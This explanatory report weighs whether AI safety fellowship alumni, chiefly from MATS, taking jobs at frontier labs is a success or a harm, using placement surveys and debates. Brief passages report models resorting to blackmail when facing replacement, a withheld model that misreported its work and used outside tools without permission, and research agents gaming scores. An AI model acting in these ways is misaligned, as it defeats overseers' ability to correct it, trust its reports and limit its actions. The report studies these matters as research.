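# Whether AI safety fellowship alumni joining frontier labs counts as success or harm

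## What do fellowships report, and where do their alumni go?

AI safety is research and policy work that tries to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, whether through misuse or because a system acts in ways its developers did not intend. The field is young, and its organisations compete for a small pool of trained people. A fellowship is a program of weeks or months that pays people to do supervised AI safety research or policy work, usually as a route into a job. Fellowships exist to enlarge the pool of trained people, which funders and organisers call field-building or capacity-building. By one estimate from April 2026, more than 20 research fellowships had started within a few years, and 2,000 to 2,500 people would go through them that year.

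Some fellowship alumni go on to work at frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable AI models, chiefly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. (Older sources call them "scaling labs".) These companies employ many safety researchers and also compete to make their models more powerful. Supporters of fellowships count a job on a lab's safety team among the best results a program can produce, while critics suspect that it helps the labs more than it helps safety. Both sides rely on the programs' own reports of placements, the jobs that alumni take after a program.

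The argument depends on the difference between safety roles and capabilities roles. A safety role's stated purpose is to make AI systems less dangerous. Examples include work on alignment (getting a system to pursue the goals its developers intend), interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and evaluations (testing a model for dangerous abilities and tendencies). A capabilities role's main effect is to make models more powerful. The standard example is a job on a pretraining team, which runs the first and largest stage of training, when a model learns from a vast amount of text.

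Some jobs at the labs have a safety purpose but also involve improving a commercial product. *Any recommendation to the juniors on where/how to gain career capital* describes two kinds of safety staff at the labs, based on interviews that MATS, the largest of the research fellowships, held in late 2025. Research staff test new ideas, while implementation staff build those ideas into commercial products, where a change that reduces harmful outputs must not make the model worse at coding or at following instructions.

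### How MATS works

MATS, a nonprofit with offices in Berkeley and London, has published more about its alumni than other fellowships have, so most of the evidence is about MATS. Ryan Kidd, now its co-executive director, told the podcast Into AI Safety that he was one of five participants in the winter 2021-22 pilot, and described how the program grew with money from Coefficient Giving, the grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy. By September 2026, 631 people had taken part.

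MATS changes its terms slightly from cohort to cohort. Its summer 2026 program ran for 12 weeks with a $15,000 stipend. For autumn 2026 it offered ten weeks with a stipend of $5,000 a month, $8,000 a month for computing, and housing, meals and travel. It also moved to three cohorts a year. About three quarters of fellows continue into a funded extension of six to twelve months, so "after the program" can mean quite different dates for different fellows.

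Each fellow works under a mentor, and many mentors work at frontier labs. In *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a January 2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution, Kidd named mentors at Anthropic and Google DeepMind as well as at nonprofits and startups. A committee of 20 to 40 researchers and heads of organisations rates mentor applicants, and MATS chooses largely on those ratings. The mentors then have a large say in which fellows get in. About 2,200 people applied for summer 2026. Those who passed two rounds of screening applied to particular mentors, the mentors ranked them, and MATS made about 120 offers.

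A fellow may thus spend months doing research for someone whose employer is hiring. This can help with finding a job. When MATS asked alumni in 2025 how the program had helped them, 21 credited a reference from their mentor and 30 a stronger résumé. MATS has also used lab employment as a measure of quality. After the winter 2023-24 program, it asked mentors what their scholars could now achieve. The mentors judged that, of the 56 scholars they assessed, 41% could get a job offer from an AI lab's safety team and 16% could found a new safety research organisation.

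### What the recruiting calls claim

Prospective fellows usually see a program's placement record in its call for applications. In its call for the ninth cohort, which closed in October 2025, MATS said that 80% of alumni who had graduated before 2025 were working on AI safety or security. These included "200+" at employers such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, the UK's AI Security Institute, RAND, Redwood Research, METR and Apollo Research.

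The first three employers on the list are frontier labs. The AI Security Institute is part of the British government, RAND is a policy research organisation, and the remaining three are independent groups that study or test AI systems, partly to check the labs' work. A total of 200 could include 30 alumni at the labs or 150, so the sentence gives readers little reason to change their minds about whether lab jobs are the best outcome or a harmful one.

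The summer 2026 call repeated the figure of about 80%, this time for alumni in general, but *Advance your career in AI alignment & security*, MATS's main web page as of September 2026, puts the share at 75%. MATS gives no reason for the drop, and the published numbers fit at least two explanations. Fewer alumni may now find safety jobs or stay in them, or the newer figure may include large recent cohorts whose members are still looking. The 2025 call left out anyone who had finished in the previous several months.

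### The 2024 survey and its erratum

The most detailed public account of what alumni do is a survey that MATS ran in early to mid 2024 among people from its first four programs. Seventy-two people answered, a response rate of 46%. Of these, 49% described their current work as a job or internship in AI alignment or control (control is the study of how to use an AI system safely even if it is untrustworthy). Another 29% were doing alignment research independently, and MATS combined the two groups for its headline figure of 78%. Only 1.4% chose "working/interning on AI capabilities".

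The 1.4% represents one person in a sample of 72, but the report printed job descriptions from three alumni who had chosen the capabilities option. According to an erratum, an earlier version had listed five, and MATS removed two who were outside the survey's scope because they had not completed the program before the winter 2023-24 cohort. Two of the remaining three had first filled in the survey in September 2024, too late to be included in the charts and percentages, but MATS kept their descriptions "for full transparency".

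Two of the three described their jobs as "Pretraining team at Anthropic" and "Alignment and pretraining at Anthropic". The third worked at an incubator run by the investor Entrepreneur First, on startups meant to boost AI safety. The percentages leave out two of the three people, so they leave out at least one of the Anthropic pretraining jobs.

The 1.4% is based on so few people that adding the two late answers to the sample would raise it to about 4%. The higher figure is not a better estimate, because other late answers may have come from people in safety jobs. The result also depends on how alumni classify their own work. A person helping safety startups ticked "capabilities", and so did a person whose job was partly alignment. Someone else in either position might well have ticked "alignment/control".

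Reported outcomes also depend on when they are measured. Of the scholars who continued into the extension in spring 2024, MATS found that 61% were working full-time on AI safety within about five months of its end, and another 22% were doing some safety-related work. However, only 6% had jobs at technical safety organisations, while 33% were doing independent research, 22% were studying for a PhD and 17% had not found employment by December 2024. Most of these scholars had hoped to join a frontier lab, but MATS found no clear case of one who had planned to and succeeded, so few or none had joined by that date.

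### Kidd's figures, and the gap between 2% and 10%

Kidd gave a breakdown of MATS alumni by type of employer in the comments on *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025), Kidd's essay urging more people to start safety organisations. A commenter who had once helped recruit for another safety group recalled that the clearest effect of that work had been on someone who then left an unrelated job to work on capabilities at OpenAI. Kidd estimated in reply that about 2% of MATS alumni worked on AI capabilities at frontier labs, and said that very few worked at OpenAI in any role.

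Kidd also reported that 27% of the alumni who work on AI safety are at for-profit companies. Since 80% of alumni work on AI safety, that is about 22% of all alumni. Kidd had first described the 27% as the share at frontier labs, and corrected this after the commenter replied that in Kidd's position they would be "very alarmed" by it.

For-profit companies include the frontier labs, but also firms such as Goodfire, an interpretability startup, and safety companies founded by alumni. The 22% is therefore an upper limit on the share of alumni doing safety work at frontier labs, and the true share could be much lower. By Kidd's numbers, about 58% of all alumni do safety work outside for-profit companies, in nonprofits, government, universities or on their own. If Kidd's categories are sound, these figures give little support to the view that MATS mainly supplies staff to Anthropic.

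A participant in another online discussion cited MATS data as showing 80% of alumni in AI safety and 10% in capabilities, which on the face of it is five times the capabilities share Kidd reported. A commenter who referred to MATS fellows as "our alumni" put the ratio of safety to capabilities roles at 8 to 1. The 10% figure in the recruiting calls is the share of alumni who have co-founded safety organisations.

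The two figures can both be right because they describe different groups. Kidd's 2% covers capabilities work at frontier labs, while the 10% covers capabilities work anywhere. It could include a machine learning engineer at a small AI company, a founder of a startup that sells AI products or an academic who works on making models more efficient. If both figures are right, two of every 100 alumni do capabilities work at a frontier lab and eight do it somewhere else, but nobody has published the breakdown that would confirm this. The gap could also come from different dates or a looser definition of capabilities work. Critics who worry about the leading companies in particular would start from 2%, while those who worry about AI progress in general would start from 10%.

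MATS's newest survey data do not establish what share of its alumni work at frontier labs. In the third quarter of 2025, 123 alumni from cohorts going back to the first responded to the survey. One table from it has a column headed "frontier lab", with values that reach 100% for a recent cohort of 18 respondents and average about 81% across the 106 people in the table. These figures cannot be the share employed by frontier labs, because a few months later Kidd put only 22% of alumni in safety jobs at for-profit companies of every kind. MATS warned that the survey was opt-in and leaned heavily towards engaged and successful alumni, and advised reading it as an upper bound on the program's effect.

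### A lab's own fellowship, and a count from outside

Anthropic runs its own fellowship, which is explicitly linked to jobs at the lab. Fellows spend four months researching safety questions that fit Anthropic's priorities, with Anthropic staff as mentors and about $15,000 a month for computing. More than 200 people have taken part since early 2025. Anthropic reports that over 35% of fellows from past cohorts joined the company full-time to work on AI safety, and that many others took safety jobs elsewhere.

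This figure is clearer than any from MATS in one respect, because it covers a single named employer that knows whom it has hired. It is also well above the share of MATS alumni at for-profit companies of all kinds, which is at most 22%, as expected for a program that lets a company watch candidates work for four months before deciding. But Anthropic itself describes the jobs as safety work, and it does not report how many of those hires later moved to other teams. It also does not state how many of the 200 belong to "past cohorts", so readers cannot convert the percentage into a number of people.

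The widest count comes from Christopher Clay, who analysed 647 profiles of participants and alumni from nine fellowships. Of these, 218 came from MATS and 118 from GovAI, which trains people in AI governance; the rest came from smaller programs, including one for journalists. Clay's clearest finding is that 21.5% had done at least one other fellowship, and 11.1% had done one after the program under study. The share who did a further fellowship was 6.9% at MATS and 20.2% at ERA, a smaller program. Some alumni who remain "in the field" have therefore gone from one training program to another, though a second fellowship may be a sensible part of a career change.

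One reader objected that Clay had not answered the biggest question, which was what proportion of alumni worked for frontier labs, at which ones, and in which roles. Clay replied with an earlier estimate of 4.5%, or around 30 people, for alumni at frontier labs who were not explicitly on a safety team. This is between the 2% and the 10% reported for MATS, but it measures something different from either. People outside a lab's safety teams may work on policy, security or sales as well as capabilities. Clay had also extracted the data partly with AI tools, judged by eye who counted as working in AI safety, and asked readers to treat the results as directional.

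### What is missing from the counts

Each of these figures records where people were at one moment, and careers in this field change quickly. Johannes Treutlein was a MATS fellow in summer 2022, then began a PhD at Berkeley, and since 2024 has worked at Anthropic on testing its alignment methods. A survey in 2023 would have counted Treutlein as an academic. Thomas Larsen, from the same cohort, joined the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, then left to found the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, and now works at the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development. Someone would have to follow the same alumni for years, and publish the results by lab and team, to learn whether they stay in lab jobs or whether those hired for safety later move into capabilities work.

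Non-response is another problem, because fellows who left AI safety, or who took a job they expect the program to disapprove of, have less reason to fill in its survey. The bias could sometimes run the other way, since a busy researcher on a lab's safety team may also ignore the survey. More than half of alumni did not respond in 2024, so even a modest difference between respondents and non-respondents could produce an error larger than the 1.4% figure for capabilities work.

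A placement also doesn't show what the fellowship changed. In 2024, only 8% of the alumni who answered a question about their progress through job applications thought MATS had contributed nothing. Most credited it with better skills or a stronger record. But these answers are guesses about what would have happened otherwise, and some fellows would have reached the same lab without the program, perhaps a year later. One alumnus told MATS that they probably would not have gone into technical research at all without the program, and that they were less than 70% sure the change was for the better.

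## Why count a safety job at a frontier lab as a success?

Supporters need to explain what safety staff can achieve inside a company, because placement counts can't show whether a lab job does any good. Neel Nanda, who leads a research team at Google DeepMind, made a short version of this argument in 2024, after a reader of MATS's report on its winter 2023-24 program questioned the scholars' preference for frontier labs. Nanda thought it extremely important that whoever builds AGI (artificial general intelligence, a system that matches people at most intellectual work) has a world-class alignment team. He also said that some alignment research requires direct access to frontier models, and that labs are a better place for new researchers to learn technical skills, especially engineering. He called himself "obviously pretty biased" and defended only placements on alignment and similar teams,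 saying that placements on capabilities teams would be bad.

Nanda's defence also depended on what the scholars had trained in. Of that cohort, 44% had worked on interpretability. He thought Anthropic's team was a fantastic option for them and saw few alternatives outside the labs. For the 18% who had worked on evaluations and demonstrations, he saw good arguments for joining either a lab or an outside evaluator. The critic replied that MATS strongly influences what fellows want to do, because it picks both the mentors and the fellows. A program with more governance mentors would probably produce fewer people who needed to work at a lab.

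### A strong alignment team wherever AI is built

The argument assumes the labs will carry on whether or not safety-minded people join them. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic, defended that assumption in a July 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin. He expected progress to slow only slightly if everyone who thinks AI is very dangerous stayed away from AI companies, because plenty of others want to win and would take up the investment and much of the talent. He also argued that a competitive company can develop safety measures cheap enough for its rivals to copy. Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president and has a large financial stake in the company's success. He believes outside groups can have just as much impact.

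The philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes a more guarded case in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025). He joined to help design the document that sets out how Anthropic's model Claude should behave. Carlsmith thinks Anthropic probably does more good than harm, though he is less sure than he would like to be. He also thinks a person can do good work inside a company that does harm overall, so the case for taking the job does not depend on the company being good overall.

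*Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023, last substantially revised in August 2024), a guide from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, takes the same view of jobs that directly target catastrophic risks, including alignment research and information security. The guide sums up its recommendation as "it's complicated". It advises against most other jobs at the labs, from model scaling to sales, for people who don't have great confidence in the company's leadership.

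Carlsmith's views show that someone can take a safety job at a lab without much endorsing what it does. He thinks the technology has a double-digit percentage chance of destroying humanity's future, and that neither Anthropic nor anyone else has an adequate plan for building superintelligence. He also thinks no private company should be able to impose such a risk on everyone. A fellowship can therefore count a hire as a success without believing that the lab is good for the world, as long as the hire's work reduces risk more than it helps the lab.

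### What access makes possible

Some safety research is hard to do from outside a lab. *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety at a frontier AI lab*, a LessWrong post by a researcher about to join a lab's safety team, gives several examples, including testing a new model against the company's own safety policy and building "model organisms", models deliberately trained to misbehave so that researchers can study them. The researcher also expects findings to reach deployed systems more directly from inside a lab, where a manager has the job of arguing for their use. An outside group has to hope that someone at the lab reads its paper, believes it and acts on it.

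For example, one of Anthropic's fellows developed a rapid-response method against jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules. Given only a handful of attacks, the method can block whole classes of similar ones. Anthropic calls this work a key component of its ASL-3 deployment safeguards, the protections it applies to models that might seriously help someone make chemical or biological weapons. A university group might have invented the method, but only Anthropic could add it to its own models' safeguards.

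Other projects from the same program depended less on working inside a lab. Fellows tested 16 frontier models in simulated companies and found that models from several labs resorted to blackmail and other harmful behaviour when they faced replacement or a conflict of goals. Another project developed a way to trace some of the internal steps behind a model's output, and its public release lets researchers elsewhere do similar work. Temporary fellows did this work, so it is not evidence that a permanent job was necessary.

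Labs also adopt ideas from outside organisations. The LessWrong researcher notes that most promising safety agendas began outside the labs, and cites AI control, which Redwood Research pioneered before labs took it up.

In 2026 outsiders also gained some of the access that used to require a job at a lab. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of the AI agents they use internally, which METR described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised embedded outside evaluators "employee-like access". Gyges (2026) objected in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it.

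The new access also comes with limits on publication. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Employees face similar limits. Carlsmith, for example, agreed to get the company's approval before publishing anything about his work there.

A junior hire may see much less than these examples suggest. *Several promising software engineers have asked me*, which advises against all jobs at frontier labs, predicts that labs will reserve key information for senior researchers, and will do so more strictly as the stakes rise. Even if that prediction is right, a junior researcher could still have ample computing power for an assigned project. But even the more sympathetic LessWrong researcher expects most new staff to spend their time advancing someone else's agenda, so they may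 have little say over which questions to study even if they have the best models to work with.

### What junior researchers learn

80,000 Hours supports Nanda's point about training. It rates lab jobs among the best ways to gain skills, contacts and credentials for AI safety, and argues that early in a career these can matter more than the direct results of the work.

*Several promising software engineers have asked me* disputes this, arguing that labs set such a high hiring bar that anyone who clears it can probably already do high-quality research elsewhere, and that new hires will find high turnover and little direct mentorship. The point about the hiring bar has some force for fellows, who have already spent months working under a mentor. But a capable researcher may still have much to learn, and few other employers can teach someone to run very large experiments. The claim about mentorship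 conflicts with what the LessWrong researcher expected, and the amount of mentorship probably varies by team.

Some of the clearest benefits to the wider field come from people who later left the labs. 80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?* points to Jade Leung, formerly OpenAI's governance lead and now chief technology officer of the UK's AI Security Institute, and to Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI and founded the AI Futures Project. Both are hand-picked successes, so they show that this route is possible but not how many people take it. A lab job can also limit someone's later options, because governments and independent evaluators may worry about applicants who still hold a financial stake in a lab.

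### Would the lab have hired someone just as good?

Suppose a lab's safety team has one vacancy and will fill it whether or not a fellowship alumnus applies. An alumnus who takes the job improves the team only by the amount they outperform the runner-up. The effect on the field also includes what the runner-up does instead, minus what the alumnus would have done elsewhere. If the alumnus would otherwise have left AI safety, the field gains roughly one researcher when the runner-up takes an equally useful job at a nonprofit, but very little when the runner-up leaves AI safety. If the team instead hires everyone who meets its standard, the lab gains the alumnus's whole output.

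The available evidence does not settle which description fits. The LessWrong researcher reports that many more people want to join lab safety teams than the teams can hire, and is unsure how much worse the next candidate would be. In the same post, the researcher also describes AI safety as short of talent. Both can be true if many people apply but few are good enough.

80,000 Hours doubts that a person's choice of job is irrelevant just because someone else would fill the position. A job offer is some evidence that the candidate would do the work better than the next person, and high salaries and fast hiring suggest that the labs cannot find enough of the people they want. 80,000 Hours uses this argument to warn people off harmful jobs, but it applies equally to useful ones.

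It is harder to argue that a fellowship is irreplaceable than that its best alumni are, because fellowships may also have trained the runner-up for the job. So many people now go through these programs that a lab that misses one candidate can often find another with similar preparation. Carlsmith's case is not typical, because he had spent nearly seven years at Open Philanthropy, much of it investigating risks from AI, and joined Anthropic for a task he thought suited him especially well. Even so, much of his uncertainty was about whether he could do more valuable work elsewhere.

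### Do safety staff change what a lab does?

In September 2026 OpenAI dropped the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra over concerns its researchers had raised during internal testing. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, explained the decision to the Wall Street Journal. The model was less honest with users than its predecessor about what it had and had not done. It was also more prone to push ahead with tasks without asking permission, at times turning to outside tools even where that might be unsafe. In other ways it was OpenAI's most capable model yet, particularly at finishing difficult tasks without help, so the company gave up something of commercial value.

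The decision is good evidence that internal safety tests can stop a release. It is weaker evidence that a lab will put safety first when it conflicts with business, since customers also dislike an assistant that misreports its work and exceeds its instructions. Zeff described such a cancellation as rare. A later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, also arrived soon after, in November, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter.

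Earlier events at OpenAI give less reason for confidence. In spring 2024 several senior members of its "superalignment" team resigned, citing a lack of support. OpenAI had reportedly not given the team the 20% of its computing power it had publicly promised, and it dissolved the team after the resignations. 80,000 Hours concludes that the hope of influencing a lab's culture or decisions should not be a big reason to join, though such influence can be a bonus.

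Employees acting together have leverage that a single new hire lacks. In autumn 2023, OpenAI's staff threatened to leave after the board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, who then regained control. More recently, according to 80,000 Hours, employees' concerns about OpenAI's political activities prompted "meaningful clarifications and commitments".

Anthropic is a harder test, because so many safety researchers already work there that Carlsmith counted the concentration as a real concern. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the company's claim that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment. Their best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models had limited capabilities and less because of safeguards or alignment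 training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their review was fairly light and relied solely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could veto or redact the review but removed nothing.

Critics can read this as a sign that years of safety hiring have achieved too little, and supporters can answer that it shows how much work remains. Either way, limited capabilities will be less reassuring as models improve. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

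Carlsmith is wary of any case for Anthropic that requires the company to do things that would greatly harm its commercial success. He also recognises that his pay and shares could distort his judgement. He plans to manage his finances so that he could comfortably leave or see the shares lose value, and says he will quit if he concludes that joining was a mistake. A fellow in a first full-time job would find those precautions harder to take.

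### Junior hires and AI agents

Junior researchers spend much of their time running experiments within an existing agenda, and AI agents can now do some of this work. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten failures in small open models, including deception, compliance with jailbreaks and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief). Five agents worked on each failure in parallel. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip, received a score and tried again, for up to 48 hours. For all ten failures, the model trained with the top-scoring method also did better than the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen.

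For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety had up to eight hours each to devise a method. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the ten failures. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to do so. At about $4 an hour each, five agents would cost roughly $130 in model time over that period, excluding chips. The researchers earned $150 an hour. Starting the agents from a human idea did not improve their results.

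The comparison favoured the agents, because they could revise their methods after seeing a score and the researchers could not. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so it includes some luck. Chen and colleagues therefore do not treat the comparison as a direct contest. They propose that people choose or build the tests, agents search for promising methods, and people refine what the agents find. Someone also has to check for cheating, which occurred in 2.4% of 1,601 agent runs. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance.

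If labs divide the work this way, a hire whose main strength is running and tuning experiments will add less than before, while someone who can tell which failures matter and whether a test measures them will add more. The agents succeeded on problems that already had public benchmarks. They have no such score to improve when the problem is how to supervise an AI system on work that people cannot judge, and their mistakes there could go unnoticed.

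The study is mixed evidence for the argument from access. Its main experiments used open models and modest computing power, and Chen and colleagues published their code, so a nonprofit or a university could repeat them. But they also used agents running on Claude Sonnet 5 to train an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. With only about 2,400 training examples, the trained model came close to the released model's scores on the ten failures. That experiment required access to Anthropic's unreleased models, which Chen had through the company's fellowship.

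## How could a placement at a frontier lab do harm?

Training that makes a model less deceptive and less sycophantic also makes it a better product, because customers want an assistant they can trust. Critics of lab placements therefore worry that a safety hire will strengthen the company's models. They also think a hire whose research is sound can still do harm by leaving outside groups short of staff, making the company look more careful than it is, or helping it steer what the rest of the field studies.

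### Feeding capabilities

Between 2018 and 2020, Adam Scholl helped the Machine Intelligence Research Institute recruit at workshops called AIRCS (AI Risk for Computer Scientists), which he considers among the closest things the field then had to MATS. His most obvious effect on anyone there was on a participant who seemed uninterested in AI safety when they began talking but had decided to work on it by the end. A few months later, the participant left a job outside machine learning to work on capabilities at OpenAI, and was still doing so when Scholl told the story in 2025.

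Scholl calls this "paradoxical impact", after drugs that sometimes have the opposite of their intended effect. He guesses that the workshops did more good than harm overall. But a single conversation can redirect someone's career, and the recruiter knows little about that person's goals and has almost no control over what they do next. Scholl also suspects that the people easiest to persuade may be the most confused about strategy, and that there may be more easy ways to increase AI risk than to reduce it.

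One case can't show how often this happens. A fellowship also knows more about its participants than a workshop recruiter does, because mentors work with fellows for months. In the comments on *AI safety undervalues founders*, Kidd told Scholl that he felt better about MATS because so few of its alumni work on capabilities at frontier labs. But he added that people in AI safety did not yet shun OpenAI when AIRCS ran, and that some companies that now hire MATS alumni could lose their good reputation in the same way. The only remedy he offered was to encourage fellows to choose their careers deliberately. He thinks the field must grow to have a chance of solving alignment in time, and accepts that some people will end up doing counterproductive work as a result.

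Scholl's recruit took a capabilities job, but Remmelt Ellen (2024) argued in *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* that even safety jobs at the labs do harm on balance. Techniques for inspecting and aligning models help engineers turn them into products, and research on dangerous abilities can give colleagues ideas for building them. Managers under competitive pressure can also assign safety staff work they did not join to do, and those who refuse may lose their jobs. Ellen had heard indirectly that Google managers were making DeepMind safety researchers work part of the time on the Gemini models, but could not confirm it.

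In his June 2025 essay, Joe Rogero wrote that he always answered "No" when software engineers asked him whether to work at a frontier lab. He thinks most safety work at the labs enables or excuses further scaling, even when nobody forces safety staff to change teams. His best example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Alignment researchers helped develop the method, and it made chatbots marketable. Rogero credits Anthropic and DeepMind with landmark safety research, but he objects that labs will use any finding to advance capabilities if they can, and that they spend far more on making models powerful than on making them safe.

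These arguments show that safety research can speed up AI development, but not by how much. The overlap between safety and capabilities research can also be useful. In *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025 Opening Remarks*, Adam Gleave (2025) urged researchers to develop safety techniques so effective that they give a company a competitive advantage. He argued that frontier developers now work in several countries and that the world is only as safe as its least safe model. A developer with little interest in safety has more reason to adopt a technique if it also improves the product.

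A dispute about training environments shows how hard it can be to classify a particular job. Training environments are practice tasks on which a model is scored, and some startups build them to sell to labs. One commenter on Kidd's essay defended environments that teach models to lie less. If models seldom lied, a lab could treat each lie as a warning sign, but today's models lie too often about whether they finished a task for that to work. A sceptic replied that the makers of an environment for navigating Wikipedia could say it helps safety by reducing false statements, when in practice it mostly makes the model more capable. An alumnus building either environment might report in a fellowship's survey that the work was alignment.

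In a comment, one of Ellen's critics argued that if safety-minded people stayed away, the lab would hire someone less skilled and less concerned about safety, and its beliefs would shift accordingly. The critic would even encourage people to take capabilities jobs, because capabilities staff see more of what a lab is building and colleagues can't dismiss their worries as the safety team's usual complaint. But if replacements are that easy to find, a safety hire also makes little difference.

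Ellen replied that looking only at individual decisions misses what a community can do together. If 80,000 Hours and similar organisations stopped recommending lab jobs, many people would learn at once that the labs had not kept their side of the bargain. The same applies to fellowships, because a program's advice reaches every fellow in a cohort. That advice would still have to persuade people who have other routes into the same jobs.

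### Whether fellows keep their motives

Someone who joins a lab to reduce risk can also gradually come to care more about the company's success, which people in the field call value drift. In 2024 Kidd said he was sympathetic to this concern and planned a workshop for fellows on safety culture at the labs. He was encouraged by mentors' ratings of fellows' motivation in the winter 2023-24 program. The median fellow scored 8 out of 10 for commitment to reducing AI risk, and 85% scored at least 6. A score of 5 meant that the fellow was partly motivated but might switch focus entirely if the work became too inconvenient.

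Another commenter pointed out that many of those mentors worked at the labs or closely with them. A mentor who has chosen a lab job is poorly placed to judge whether a fellow wants one for the wrong reasons, and has a personal stake in believing such jobs are not harmful. Kidd replied that lab mentors gave an average score of 7.3, compared with 8.0 from other mentors, and rated 78% of their fellows at 6 or above, compared with 90%. Of the fellows who scored 5 or lower, 63% had a lab mentor, compared with 27% of those who scored higher.

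Kidd's figures imply that about a third of the fellows had a mentor at a lab, so the high overall rating did not come from lab employees alone. Kidd recognised that the breakdown could mean either that lab mentors are stricter judges or that they attract fellows who care less about reducing risk. The commenter thought the second explanation much more likely. If so, the fellows with the best connections to the labs are also the ones whose motives are most in doubt.

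Even a perfect rating would describe someone only at the end of a training program, before years of salary, shares and friendships at a company that could change them. People can also move toward safety work, and Kidd knew of one alumnus who had joined a capabilities team and switched to safety projects as soon as possible. He would rather have committed people than uncommitted ones even on capabilities teams, though he accepted that MATS must weigh this against the research skills it has given them.

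### Draining outside organisations

Akash, the reader to whom Nanda defended lab placements, worked in AI policy and agreed that placing people on lab safety teams could do good. But Akash doubted that it was the best use of a training program, because the labs were already extremely popular and could outbid governments for technical staff. When MATS asked its fellows in 2024 which employers they wanted to meet at a careers fair, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI were the top choices. Akash thought government institutes, METR or new projects would usually gain more from the same person. At ERA, another fellowship, two thirds of fellows were due to work on governance or technical governance, and Akash wanted MATS to move towards a similar mix.

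Kidd replied that MATS could not find enough mentors. It had approached seven governance and strategy researchers for summer 2023, and only one was interested. For the programs after that winter it approached 25, and seven more expressed interest. It confirmed four governance mentors for summer 2024. Other programs, including GovAI's and RAND's, already used much of the available talent. Kidd also thought larger lab safety teams with more committed members were good in themselves, so he did not accept that each lab hire was a loss to the field.

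Kidd did see how labs could drain talent from policy work. Lab jobs tend to offer better pay and conditions, and people choosing between two useful roles may pick the more comfortable one without considering how many others are doing the same. He expected MATS to add to this problem only if the labs kept hiring and policy organisations failed to make attractive offers, which he thought unlikely. In his 2025 essay, however, he wrote that frontier AI companies had been growing two- or threefold each year, while deployed safety research talent was growing only 1.25-fold. The company figure is not specific to safety teams, but it suggests that the labs' demand for staff is higher than he had expected.

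A 2026 exchange about METR gives a rough idea of how much experienced talent the labs have absorbed. When someone complained that METR had used up too much of the community's talent, its founder, Beth Barnes, replied that only two or three of its current employees had held full-time technical safety jobs before joining. Another participant named more than a dozen colleagues with long histories in AI safety, and Barnes answered that most had been students, grantmakers or policy staff.

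Barnes contrasted METR with Anthropic, and from memory named 30 people at Anthropic who had already spent years on technical safety. She expected to be wrong about two or so and thought there might be another 30 she was less sure about. A participant in the exchange agreed that Anthropic had had a "massive negative" effect on the supply of technical safety talent, but thought Google DeepMind's effect was moderate, partly because many of its staff prefer to live in London.

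The list is less damaging to Anthropic than its length suggests. Barnes classed 21 of the 30 people as former members of safety teams at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, so in those cases Anthropic mostly took staff from its rivals. Barnes listed only nine under academia and nonprofits. Barnes also runs an organisation that competes for the same people, and everyone on the list was experienced. A fellowship alumnus who turns down METR or a government institute for Anthropic is a loss to that organisation, but nonprofits lose nothing when Anthropic hires an alumnus who would not otherwise have found a job in AI safety.

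Oliver Habryka, who runs the organisation behind the forum LessWrong, thinks that counting technical staff misses the more serious loss, which is of people who can found organisations, communicate or work across several fields. A research fellowship that recruits mainly for technical skill would not replace them even if it trained more researchers than the labs could hire.

One commenter on Kidd's essay said a sceptic might see MATS as spending scarce AI safety charitable funds on recruiting and training staff for some of the best-funded companies in the world. This complaint is strongest where a lab would have paid for the training itself, as Anthropic does with its own fellowship.

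### Lending credibility

Safetywashing means using safety work or safety staff to make a company look more careful than it is. According to Ellen, engineers who would hesitate to join a reckless company may accept a job at one with a respected safety team, politicians may trust its lobbyists more, and customers may trust its products more. Safety researchers can have this effect even if they are sincere.

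Organisations that recommend lab jobs may lend the labs credibility too. Ellen complained to 80,000 Hours that its job board listed roles in IT support, product research and prompt engineering at the labs, and that the board described these roles as "handpicked" to help with the world's most pressing problems. 80,000 Hours removed one listing that looked more focused on capabilities than it had when first advertised. A staff member defended the rest, arguing that lab jobs outside safety can also be the best step for some readers. Fellowships do something similar when they put Anthropic and OpenAI near the top of their list of employers. The companies' prestige attracts applicants, who are then reassured about the companies by the program's approval.

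Kidd called safetywashing a valid concern but disagreed that it was the main thing alumni at for-profit companies were doing. The harm is plausible, but nobody in these exchanges offered evidence of its size, such as how many engineers joined a lab because of its safety team or how many laws were weaker as a result.

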